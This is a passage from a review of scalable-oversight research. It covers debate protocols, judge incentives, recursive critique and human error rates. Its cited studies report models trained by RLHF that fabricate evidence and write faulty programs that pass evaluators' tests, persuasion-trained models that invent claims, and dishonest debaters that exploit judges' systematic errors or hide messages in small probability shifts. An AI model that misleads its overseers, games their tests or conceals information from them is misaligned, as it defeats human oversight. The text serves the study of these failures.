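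Wells and colleagues also put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the version without a critic, and they caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. They suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time.

### Models that learn to mislead people

In the best-known test with human evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models with about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs. The rewards imitated human approval. For the stories, the rewards came from models trained on people's ratings. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of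 2.4 simple tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Training hardly changed how often the models were right.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted, before → after |
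|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On programming, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's faulty programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's faulty programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which led people to rely on tests. On the stories, the trained model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

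In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems in the story task. The training program had cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were never given the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could only favour answers that sounded plausible.

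Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of hacking. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and hacking still did not appear, so the original result seems fragile. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, whose instructions were also cut short in about a third of cases.

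The human judgments remain good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from models trained in this way, but they are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such models. The programming result is stronger because the reward was designed to copy a shortcut that people really take, and the model learned to exploit it.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models to change the beliefs of a simulated listener. With a stubborn listener, the average shift in belief rose from 0.37 to 0.86 for one model. On one set of test cases, the number of fabricated claims per conversation grew from about one to more than six. It is unknown whether people would have believed those claims.

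*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) did test people, but it compared kinds of explanation, not models before and after training. It measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The AI was right half the time. False trust was highest when people read an explanation that argued only for the AI's answer, and lowest when they read points for and against it. This result is consistent with debate's advantage over consultancy, though nobody had trained the AI to write explanations that win approval.

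### How much the reward favours truth

A judge can be accurate and still give an AI no reason to be honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge who believes whatever the AI says. This judge is exactly as accurate as the AI, but would reward a lie as much as the truth, so training would do nothing to keep the AI truthful.

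They propose measuring the incentive directly with the agent score difference. An AI argues for the true answer, and the judge states a probability, *p*(true), that this answer is correct. In a separate session, the AI argues for the false answer, and the judge states a probability, *p*(false), for that one. The score is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

The two probabilities come from different conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge gives 0.8 to the true answer and 0.6 to the false one, the score is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so the score is zero.

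A sceptical judge, by contrast, might accept 60% of true answers and 20% of false ones. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the trusting judge is also right 90% of the time and the sceptic only 62%. But if we treat the acceptance rates as probabilities, the sceptic's score is about 1.1. A developer who chose between the two judges on accuracy would pick the trusting one, who teaches the AI nothing. This difference between a judge's accuracy and how much the judge teaches the AI also explains how Wells and colleagues' proposer kept improving while the judge's accuracy fell.

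The trusting judge is still better for someone who only wants to use the AI's current answers. A developer training the AI also needs to know what the AI would gain by changing its behaviour.

Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Some of the stronger models arguing for answers had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate favoured the truth most. Consultancy did worse than rewarding the AI for matching the judge's unaided opinion, apparently because the consultant could manipulate the judge in conversation. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference.

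The experiment involved no training. The researchers told the models which answer to defend, so the result depends on how well those models imitate a dishonest AI. A trained policy may find lies that a model following instructions would not produce, and a score measured before training would then be too high. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of judge error on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

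## Debate theory when the human is wrong on a small share of questions

Experiments show how debate works with particular judges on questions somebody can already answer, but theorists want guarantees for questions nobody can check directly. UK AISI describes the idea behind scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon." If people are wrong about a few of the easier problems, the usual guarantees no longer ensure a correct verdict, and the known fixes are incomplete.

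### One path through a million questions

Suppose an AI has written a social science paper, and we want to know whether its main conclusion is sound. The answer depends on ten smaller questions, such as whether the statistical model suits the data, and each of those depends on ten more. After six levels there are a million questions, each simple enough for a person to answer directly. People could reach a verdict by answering them all and combining the answers level by level, but that would take too much work to be practical.

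A debate follows a single path through this tree. One AI, usually called Alice, defends the conclusion by answering the ten questions below it. Her opponent, Bob, picks an answer he thinks is wrong, and Alice defends it by answering the ten questions below that one. After six such choices they reach an end question, and a person decides whether Alice answered it correctly. If her conclusion is false, at least one of the ten answers supporting it must be false, and the same holds at every level. A capable Bob can therefore pick a false answer each time and reach an end question that Alice answered incorrectly.

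The mathematical models treat the person as an oracle, a source that answers every question put to it. The proofs show that the debate reaches the verdict that the whole tree of human answers would have produced, whether or not it is true.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of a debate a judge must inspect. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the debate or the original problem, to be sure of the right verdict.

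Their main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a computation consists of *s* simple logical steps, each of which takes two bits and produces one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob gives the number of one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then reads the disputed result and its two inputs. The total is at most

log₂ *s* + 3.

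For a computation of a million steps, this is about 23 bits. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the same technique works for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, and that the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. For a million-bit input they give a figure of about 20 bits, which is roughly the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on the whole input. The theorem allows some multiple of that minimum. If judging the original debate took a trillion steps, cross-examination would require only about 43 bits. Choosing at random what to read would save the judge at most a few bits.

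These results assume a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of adding human judgments as an open problem.

Of the 23 bits the judge reads, 20 only specify which step to check, and the verdict depends on that step alone. A judge who misjudges it gives the wrong verdict, whereas a teacher who misjudges one of 1,000 answers can still give nearly the right grade. Second and third opinions would usually correct a random mistake, but not a systematic one.

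### Why a low average error rate is not enough

Debaters influence which question a debate ends on, and a human judges that question. If people misjudge 0.1% of a million possible end questions, there are 1,000 misjudged questions, and a dishonest debater needs to reach only one that decides the case. The debate can therefore go wrong more often than the one time in a thousand expected if it ended on a random question.

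Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim and can construct many different arguments for it. Each contains one false answer, to an end question that people have a 0.1% chance of misjudging. A single argument will almost certainly fail. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one argument succeeds is 63% with 1,000 arguments and 99.3% with 5,000. Alice does not have to know which questions people are likely to misjudge, because training on the judge's verdicts would reward whichever arguments happened to work.

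Bob can't prevent this by debating well. He can follow the error to the right end question, but he loses if the person judging it approves the false answer. A dishonest Bob can likewise beat an honest Alice by leading the debate to a true answer that people wrongly reject.

One defence is to have the judge choose questions at random, so the AI cannot steer the choice. The conference organiser described by Zhang and colleagues does this by checking one of a schedule's 200 requirements at random. However, if the schedule breaks only one requirement, the organiser would need about 600 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it. With that many checks, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check would cause a perfect schedule to fail almost half the time. Debate replaces the 600 checks with one, but it lets the debaters influence which requirement is checked.

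### Letting the opponent rewrite some answers

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlined how developers might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. Systematic human error was a weak point in that argument, and in May 2025 Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, proposed a partial remedy.

Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. If researchers know where some of the errors are, they can deal with those separately. He also assumes that the tree of questions would lead to a safe result if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones.

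The remedy lets Bob choose a rule that marks at most a share ε of all questions. Whenever the debate needs a human answer to a marked question, Bob can replace that answer with any other.

To see why this helps, suppose Alice's claim is false and would win only because people misjudge certain questions. Those questions make up no more than ε, so Bob can mark exactly those and substitute the right answers, which defeats the claim. The rule works even if Bob is dishonest, and he may also overturn answers that people got right. Alice therefore wins only if her argument would hold under every possible set of errors of that size. Irving writes that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win if and only if she has such an argument.

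If there are a million equally common questions and ε is 0.1%, Bob can change the answers to up to 1,000 of them. Whether a true claim survives these changes depends on how the evidence for it is structured.

| What the claim needs | Human answers in its favour | Changes needed to defeat it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer must be yes | 1,000,000 | 1 | Fails |
| More than half must be yes | 500,400 | 400 | Fails |
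| More than half must be yes | 600,000 | 100,000 | Survives |
| At least one must be yes | 5,000 | 5,000 | Survives |

The first row is the most troubling, because a long mathematical proof has this form. Every step has to be right, so Bob can defeat a correct proof by changing the verdict on one step. A computer can check a formal proof without human judgment, but many arguments about policy or science have steps that only people can assess.

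The rule reduces misses but increases false alarms. When Alice loses, her claim may still be true but have too little independent support. If another debate tested the opposite claim under the same rule, that claim could also fail, leaving the question undecided.

### The share of which questions?

A limit of 0.1% means little until we know which questions to count and how often each one comes up. Irving considers both a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution, made up of the end questions that trained debaters reach.

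Trained debaters might lead people to strange questions that almost nobody would otherwise ask. People could be wrong about every one of these questions and still be right about 99.9% of ordinary ones. Irving therefore warns that a low error rate on a natural distribution of questions does not make debate safe.

Both ways of setting Bob's limit have a drawback. If the limit applies to ordinary questions, he may be able to mark all the strange ones, because they make up such a small share. Then no argument that depends on them can win, however good it is. If the limit applies to the questions that debates actually reach, Bob can mark only a few of those, so good arguments have a better chance. But someone must then show that people are reliable on those strange questions.

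Researchers can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, whereas they may never know the natural distribution precisely. With either distribution, they still have to assume that people are wrong on no more than ε of the questions.

### A saved copy that marks the questions

Bob has to commit to his marks before the debate. If he could decide during it, he would mark whichever question turned out to be decisive. But he can't write out a complete list, because even for 100-bit questions the list would need more than 10³⁰ entries.

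Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob before the debate begins and use the copy, called Cliff, in place of a list.

1. Alice and Bob receive the question for debate.
2. The overseers save a copy of Bob's state at that moment. This copy is Cliff.
3. They draw sample questions from the chosen distribution and ask Cliff whether he would mark each one, to verify that he stays within the limit.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever they need a human answer, the overseers ask Cliff about that question, and if he marks it, Bob sets the answer.

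The overseers restore Cliff to his saved state before every question, so he can't use earlier questions to work out which answers matter. Alice and Bob can both anticipate what he will mark. The test in step 3 needs no human judgment, so it can include many questions. If the limit is 0.1%, a copy that obeys it would mark about 10 or fewer of 10,000 sample questions, while one that marks 1% of all questions would mark about 100.

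The unsolved problem is how much Cliff has to work out before the debate starts. He must recognise every weak point Alice might exploit, including those in parts of the tree she has not yet described. Irving suggested building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but did not know how to do it. Dividing Bob's allowance among the branches, say 100 marked questions for each of ten branches, fails because the same question can appear in different branches, so marks in one branch also affect the others.

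Realistic debaters also have limited computing power, so Irving expects that Bob could mark only sets of questions with a reasonably short description. "Every question that involves converting currencies" would qualify, but a thousand unrelated questions might not. This limit may do less harm than it seems to, because systematic human errors often follow patterns. However, the errors that a trained Alice finds may not follow a pattern anyone can describe.

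### Wei Dai's two objections

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could measure ε. Irving wanted an assumption about people that experiments could verify, but many important questions have no known answers to check people's answers against.

Irving gave two replies. The first was that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example by giving a team of experts extra time. Comparing ordinary judgments with these better ones would give some idea of ε, provided that researchers also knew the right distribution of questions, which he acknowledged is hard. It would also be expensive, because showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1% requires examining about 3,000 questions and finding no errors. If the experts shared some of the ordinary judges' misconceptions, the comparison would miss those errors and underestimate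 ε.

Irving's other reply was that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on some useful task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing." It would give as much protection as possible without making the system useless, but nobody would know whether people's real error rate was higher than the chosen ε, in which case the guarantee would not hold.

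Dai also asked which claims could survive Bob's changes. He imagined replacing the human with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If Alice claims that a particular program stops, Bob can mark every question relevant to that program, because those questions are a tiny share of all questions about programs. Alice then wins only if she can prove the claim without the oracle.

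The same thing could happen in a debate about the side effects of one drug. If one in 10,000 of the questions people normally answer concerns that drug, a limit of 0.1% lets Bob mark all of them. Dai noted that his own objection depends on Bob choosing his marks after learning the topic, as he does in the version with Cliff. If Bob had to choose earlier, he couldn't target the drug, but he would have to anticipate human errors on every possible topic.

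Counting only the questions that arise in debates about the drug would weaken the objection, since Bob could then mark only 0.1% of those. But people would have to be 99.9% reliable on that subject, and non-experts are likely to make systematic mistakes on specialised subjects. Answering one of Dai's two objections therefore makes the other harder to answer, because a broader distribution of questions makes a low error rate easier to establish but makes it harder for true claims to survive.

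### What a jury could add

Irving's rule changes the debate but not the judge's errors. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) focuses on the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, it shows how systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, calls urgently for solutions, and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the danger.

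In the tree with a million end questions, each judge misjudges 1,000. If three judges made their mistakes independently, two or more would be wrong together on only about three questions, so Alice would have far fewer weak points to find.

If the judges share even a tenth of their errors, though, all three are wrong on about 100 questions, and Alice's search is only about ten times harder than with one judge. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata predicted larger panels would not remove such shared errors. A diverse jury would also help Irving's protocol, because a lower error rate would allow a smaller ε, which would defeat fewer true claims.

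They also argue that a jury must be reliable on any claim a hostile debater can reach, not just on average. The jury experiments by Carro and colleagues do not test this, because the researchers assigned the statements that the debaters argued for. Jurors can be right on most assigned statements and still share a few misconceptions, which a debater would look for if it could choose its own claims. Voudouris, Witte and Akata left several design questions open, including whether jurors should deliberate, how to use their stated confidence, and whether to combine people with AIs.

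### Arguments too complicated to refute

A debate can also go wrong even when the human answers every question correctly. Suppose Alice presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and Bob lacks the computing power to find it. He may know her conclusion is wrong, but he can only guess which step to challenge. In 999 cases out of 1,000 he picks a sound step, the human correctly confirms it, and Alice wins. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, a problem Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020.

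Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, avoids the problem for arguments whose conclusions stay the same when a few supporting claims change. An honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent. This guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both limits for the same class of arguments. In its protocol, Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob can either pursue one of these or show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

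In one example, Alice's claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it. If she says that 50 do, a single wrong paper would make her conclusion false, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. He can instead object that her claim is too sensitive to a single error. If she says that 66 do, her claim can be false only if at least 17 of them are wrong, in which case Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a wrong paper by checking one at random.

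With three levels of such claims, Bob has about a 1 in 60 chance of reaching a false end answer on each attempt, so 300 attempts would expose Alice with a probability above 99%. That is far fewer than the tree's 970,299 end questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

The proofs take the human answers as given, but rejecting sensitive arguments offers some protection when those answers are wrong. If Bob insists on a two-thirds majority at every level, a false claim in the three-level tree must rest on at least 17³, or 4,913, false end answers. People who misjudge 0.1% of the end questions would approve fewer than 1,000 of these false answers, so Bob could still find one they would reject.

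This protection weakens as the tree gets deeper. For Alice to escape entirely, people would have to misjudge 17% of the end questions in a tree with one level, 3% with two, 0.5% with three and 0.09% with four. At four levels, an error rate of 0.1% could be enough if the errors fell on the right questions. Harder problems generally need deeper trees, so they would also need more accurate human answers.

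Li and colleagues describe a related result by Chen and colleagues (2026), in which a single AI has to prove its answer without an opponent. The result gives efficient proofs for computations that consult a human, provided that corrupting a small share of the human's answers would not change the outcome. Irving's rule imposes a similar condition on Alice. An argument that depends on one judgment is a problem both when that judgment may be wrong and when Bob may be unable to find it.

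### True statements that mislead

A debater can also influence a judge without saying anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove that the bridge is unsafe with accurate evidence, chosen to also suggest poor maintenance. The judge then reaches the correct verdict on the bridge but also forms a view about what caused the damage, which nobody debated.

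Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a debate in which Alice must estimate a probability at each step of a computation and Bob can challenge bad estimates. Alice shifts every estimate slightly up or down, depending on the hidden message. Small enough shifts hardly change her chance of winning, but the information they carry accumulates over the steps.

The largest shift for which the proof guarantees that Alice's chances stay almost unchanged is less than 1 part in 2,400. If each step is close to a coin toss, conveying a single yes-or-no message with such small shifts would take on the order of a million steps or more. A debater choosing between whole pieces of evidence about a bridge could convey much more with each choice, though the theorem does not cover that case. Holland and colleagues propose addressing the small shifts by letting Bob challenge a consistent bias over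 many steps. Checking 100 steps together can reveal a bias about ten times smaller than checking one, but it gives the judge more work.

Their theorem concerns hidden information, not wrong verdicts. As evidence that framing can change what an audience believes, they cite Hu and colleagues (2026), who illustrate how language models can manipulate beliefs without relying on directly false claims.

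Holland and colleagues note that framing may also influence a judge's later decisions, which would make Irving's ε harder to define. His model assigns each question fixed probabilities of different human answers, regardless of what the person has read before. But someone who has spent an hour reading about neglected maintenance may judge an ambiguous photograph of a crack differently from someone who has not. Researchers could treat everything the person has read as part of the question, but they would then have to estimate people's error rate over every possible combination of question and preceding debate, including combinations that an AI had chosen to mislead the judge.

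## Judging critiques of critiques

Debate breaks a hard question into easier ones, while recursive critique has people judge other judgments of the answer to the whole question. Someone who can't check an answer may be able to check a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. In the main experiment, people who read critiques were far more accurate than people who answered unaided, but most of that advantage disappeared when the unaided group put in equal effort and chose answers by vote.

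### A critic that finds bugs and invents them

The first level is a single critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a GPT-4-class model to review code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them, so that the errors would be known. The contractors tried to choose bugs that an existing AI critic would miss at least once in three attempts. The contractors then compared critiques of the altered code, and the model learned to write the kind they preferred.

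The trained critic caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, far more often than people did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade adjustable by sampling 28 critiques of each program and keeping the one with the highest value of

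predicted rating + *w* × number of passages criticised.

A larger *w* favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

In another condition, contractors started from the AI's critique and edited it, so they were judging a critique instead of writing one. They often deleted comments and less often added any. Their edited reviews contained fewer false complaints than the AI's own but were only about as complete, so the contractors did little about the bugs the AI had missed.

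McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second contractor read the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" examples. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only examples that the critic had flagged, and the critiques may have swayed the reviewers.

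### One question passing through the levels

McAleese and colleagues described critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling and did not know when a second step would be worthwhile. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested further steps in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and they proposed that judging a critique is easier still and that the pattern continues at higher levels.

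In the protocol, two people separately answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. A critic reads both answers, then answers the same question. A second-level reviewer reads the two answers and two critiques, and a third-level reviewer also reads two second-level reviews.

The instructions to participants include an example about a Chinese text on traditional crafts. Its question is which option does not show the value of passing these crafts on.

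1. **Answers.** One person chooses A, farm tools such as ploughs, because that option is about using tools. Another chooses B, medical pottery and bamboo utensils, because the text mentions pottery only for the kitchen.
2. **Critiques.** The first critic rejects A because the text lists farm tools among the things that bear the marks of handicraft, and chooses B. The second critic also chooses B.
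3. **Critique of the critiques.** The reviewer confirms that the text has kitchen pottery where option B has medical pottery, and chooses B. The reviewer finds one of the second critic's arguments about A weak, but this does not affect the answer.

A third-level reviewer would read two reviews like the last one. By the second level, the reviewer compares two phrases instead of weighing four options against a text. In this example, though, one of the original answers was right and both critics had recognised it, so the second-level reviewer had no error to correct.

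### Accuracy, time and confidence

The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time labelling data. They worked on questions from five Chinese exams, 64 from each, with up to 20 minutes per question at each level and no reference materials. The table gives accuracy, with average minutes and confidence (from 1 to 5) in brackets.

| Exam | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques |
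|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% (18.4, 3.1) | 58.1% (17.0, 3.3) | 60.9% (15.8, 3.5) |
| Mathematics | 66.3% (14.6, 3.2) | 82.5% (14.6, 3.9) | 90.6% (15.5, 4.0) |
| Chinese | 71.6% (17.8, 3.8) | 78.7% (13.9, 4.0) | 84.4% (10.3, 4.1) |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% (16.7, 3.9) | 75.0% (16.0, 4.2) | 79.7% (15.0, 4.3) |
| Civil service | 69.7% (16.3, 3.8) | 84.4% (15.5, 4.0) | 85.9% (12.6, 4.0) |

Wen and colleagues added a third level for two exams. Accuracy rose again, to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics. Reviewers took about 14 minutes in each, and their average confidence was 3.8 in English and 4.0 in mathematics.

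These results do not directly measure how well people judge critiques. Everyone answered the original question, and people at higher levels could draw on more previous attempts. A reviewer could have ignored the critics' reasoning and worked out the answer independently, using the previous attempts as hints. A more direct test would be to ask reviewers whether each critique was sound.

### The same effort spent on voting

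Each second-level verdict requires two answers, two critiques and a final review, or five pieces of work in total. With the same effort, five people could answer and vote, or three critics could read the same two answers and vote. The results below are averaged over the five exams.

| Method | Pieces of work | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 64.3% |
| One critique | 3 | 75.7% |
| Vote of five answers | 5 | 75.8% |
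| Vote of three critiques | 5 | 78.8% |
| One critique of critiques | 5 | 80.3% |

The second level beat a vote of five answers in every exam, by 4.5 points on average. Its lead over three critics was 1.6 points, or five questions out of 320, which could easily be due to chance. The two methods tied in the Chinese exam, although the second-level reviewers needed less time than the critics. The third level beat the best vote of equal effort by two or three questions out of 64 in each exam.

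Wen and colleagues also compared each reviewer with a simple count of the answers the reviewer had seen. Second-level reviewers beat this count by 3 to 9 points, which they took as evidence that the reviewers contributed new insight. But the count is a weak baseline. It gives the two original answers as much weight as those of the two critics who had read them, and it was less accurate than the average critic in all five exams.

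### Errors that everyone below had missed

A reviewer can improve accuracy by choosing well when the earlier answers disagree. Finding the right answer when all the earlier ones are wrong is harder. Wen and colleagues report how often AI critics did this, but not how often people did.

The human accuracy figures don't show whether critics can find errors that both people made. In mathematics, the two answers that critics read were each right 66% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, exactly one answer would be right on 45% of questions and both would be right on 44%. A critic who always picked a right answer when there was one would score 89% without finding any error that both people made. The critics scored 82.5%, so they may not have found any such errors.

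This matters most when the critics share a misconception. Suppose each of two critics is right 80% of the time. The reviewer keeps the right answer 98% of the time when both critics have it, finds it 80% of the time when one does, and finds it 10% of the time when neither does. If the critics' errors are independent, the reviewer's accuracy is

0.64 × 0.98 + 0.32 × 0.80 + 0.04 × 0.10 ≈ 89%.

If they always make the same mistakes, it is

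0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 80%,

so the extra level adds nothing.

### When an AI writes the answers and critiques

The next experiment used harder mathematics questions and an exam for students majoring in English. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, wrote everything at the levels below the human reviewer. The brackets again give minutes and confidence.

| What the person did | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 72B | English, 7B |
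|---|---|---|---|
| Answered alone | 43.8% (23.2, 2.2) | 43.8% (23.2, 2.2) | 34.4% (22.4, 3.2) |
| Judged two AI answers | 53.1% (22.9, 2.6) | 68.8% (25.4, 3.4) | 59.4% (17.6, 3.8) |
| Judged two AI critiques | 56.3% (23.9, 3.2) | 70.3% (21.3, 3.6) | 67.2% (18.1, 3.8) |
| Judged two second-level AI reviews | 54.7% (16.6, 3.1) | 65.6% (22.9, 3.5) | 64.1% (16.5, 3.8) |
| *The AI's own answers* | *46.1%* | *63.3%* | *52.3%* |

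With the larger model on English, people scored 67.2% when they judged two AI answers, and the AI's own answers were right 65.6% of the time. People beat the deference baseline in all four pairings, by 2 to 7 points. They fell slightly short of it in the earlier experiment where people researched a single GPT-4 answer online. Seeing two answers may have helped, because a disagreement between them shows that the AI is unsure. A vote among several AI answers would use the same information without a person, but the comparison doesn't include such a vote.

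Judging AI critiques raised accuracy further in the three pairings in the table, though in two of them by only one or two questions out of 64. Judging second-level reviews lowered accuracy in all three. The steady improvement seen when people wrote everything did not continue to the third level.

AI reviewers gained little from extra levels of critique. Wen and colleagues tested two models, of 9 billion and 14 billion parameters, on two sets of questions that each model got right less than 70% of the time. The first critique raised accuracy by 0.8 to 10.6 points. Adding two more levels changed accuracy by −1.2 to +1.3 points.

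They also used the critics' verdicts on mathematics solutions to train a reward model, which then picked the best of several new solutions. Letting the supervised model critique itself first generally gave better results when it was larger than the 7-billion-parameter critic. Direct critique worked better when the critic was the stronger model, perhaps because the weaker model's self-critiques misled the critic. Extra levels of critique, like a single level, seem to require an AI that knows more than its judge.

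### How errors add up

In a chain of critiques, the last reviewer can overrule everyone below. Other kinds of recursive evaluation are less forgiving. A ten-step argument may be sound only if all ten steps are, and a person who is right about each step 95% of the time will, as with a series of ten checks, get all ten right only about 60% of the time. If three independent reviewers vote on each step, the majority is right with probability

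0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 99.3%,

and all ten verdicts are right about 93% of the time. This takes 30 judgments instead of ten.

If all three reviewers misjudge the same 5% of steps, their chance of getting all ten steps right stays at 60%. If they share errors on 2% of steps and make the rest of their errors independently, that chance rises to about 79%, and adding more reviewers could not raise it above 82%.

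### Steps on which experts disagree

The calculation also assumes that each step has a right answer that reviewers usually recognise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that some sub-questions will remain difficult matters of judgment. In its example, researchers are assessing whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals, and they have to decide how much they can learn about it from an experiment on a different model, built to have a known flaw. Experts can disagree about this, and if they misjudge it, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment could be wrong.

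Existing protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each sub-question. Breaking up a problem still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but how often they are in alignment research is an open question. Adding reviewers to a disputed step measures expert opinion more precisely but doesn't show that the majority is right. Nineteenth-century physicists widely agreed that light travels through a medium called the aether, and it took experiments and a new theory to change their minds.

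*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of test data by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, shows how common such disagreement can be. Lawyers, doctors and experts in the invented language Lojban reviewed AI-written arguments sentence by sentence. Each question had arguments for both a right and a wrong answer. Two experts reviewed each sentence, or three for law. Exactly one expert objected to 890 of the 4,843 sentences (18%). If disputes occurred independently at that rate, ten sentences supporting a conclusion would all be undisputed only about 13% of the time.

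Some of those lone objections must have arisen because the other reviewer overlooked a flaw, and a second look could settle them. Others are real disputes. For example, one Lojban expert rejected both answers to 18 of the 48 questions because the answers broke a rule of sentence construction. The other expert explained that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking that kind of rule makes a sentence ungrammatical.

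Doctors also had trouble with a set of 319 medical questions, chosen so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. Two doctors with web access answered each question, taking a median of 29 minutes. On 97 questions, neither gave the official answer. The doctors or the answer key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ.

The doctors could see GPT-4's answers, and for the last 170 questions the researchers told them that GPT-4 was right on only 20%. The doctor who answered every question then agreed with GPT-4 less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the official answer more often (58%, up from 46%). The other doctors did not change. The warning may have made one doctor less deferential to GPT-4, but this is weak evidence because the questions before and after the warning were different.

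### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* because most oversight experiments record only whether a judge's verdict was right. In those experiments, a judge who rejects a faulty proof because of an imagined error gets full credit. Their five datasets also describe or locate the actual errors.

| Dataset | Contents | What experts recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 mathematics and science problems | The step containing an inserted error |
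| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions | Problems in GPT-4's reasoning |
| CELS | 452 arguments on law, surgery and Lojban | Problems in each sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 advanced science questions | The first false step in a misleading solution |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | Whether the program works, and problems in arguments about it |

The programming data show that an argument can reach the right verdict through flawed reasoning. GPT-4 wrote an argument for and against each program, so one of the two always reached the right verdict. Programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that did. A second-level reviewer who checked only the verdict would have approved all 648.

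Researchers could also use datasets like these to get the missing figure for human reviewers of critiques, by selecting cases where both critics overlooked a marked error and counting how often the next reviewer found it.

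## People reviewing AI-written code and AI-given grades

In the simplest kind of monitoring, a person reviews the AI's work with no opposing AI or critic to point out flaws. People do this well when an error causes a visible failure, such as a test that does not pass. They do much worse when the work looks finished but breaks a requirement that nobody has tested. In one study of a coding agent, people fixed only 39% of these hidden defects and were usually confident about the programs they left broken. A clear standard helps but does not guarantee a full correction. In one experiment, teachers could work out that a grade was three points too high or too low, but the grades they gave were still 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair one on average.

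### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

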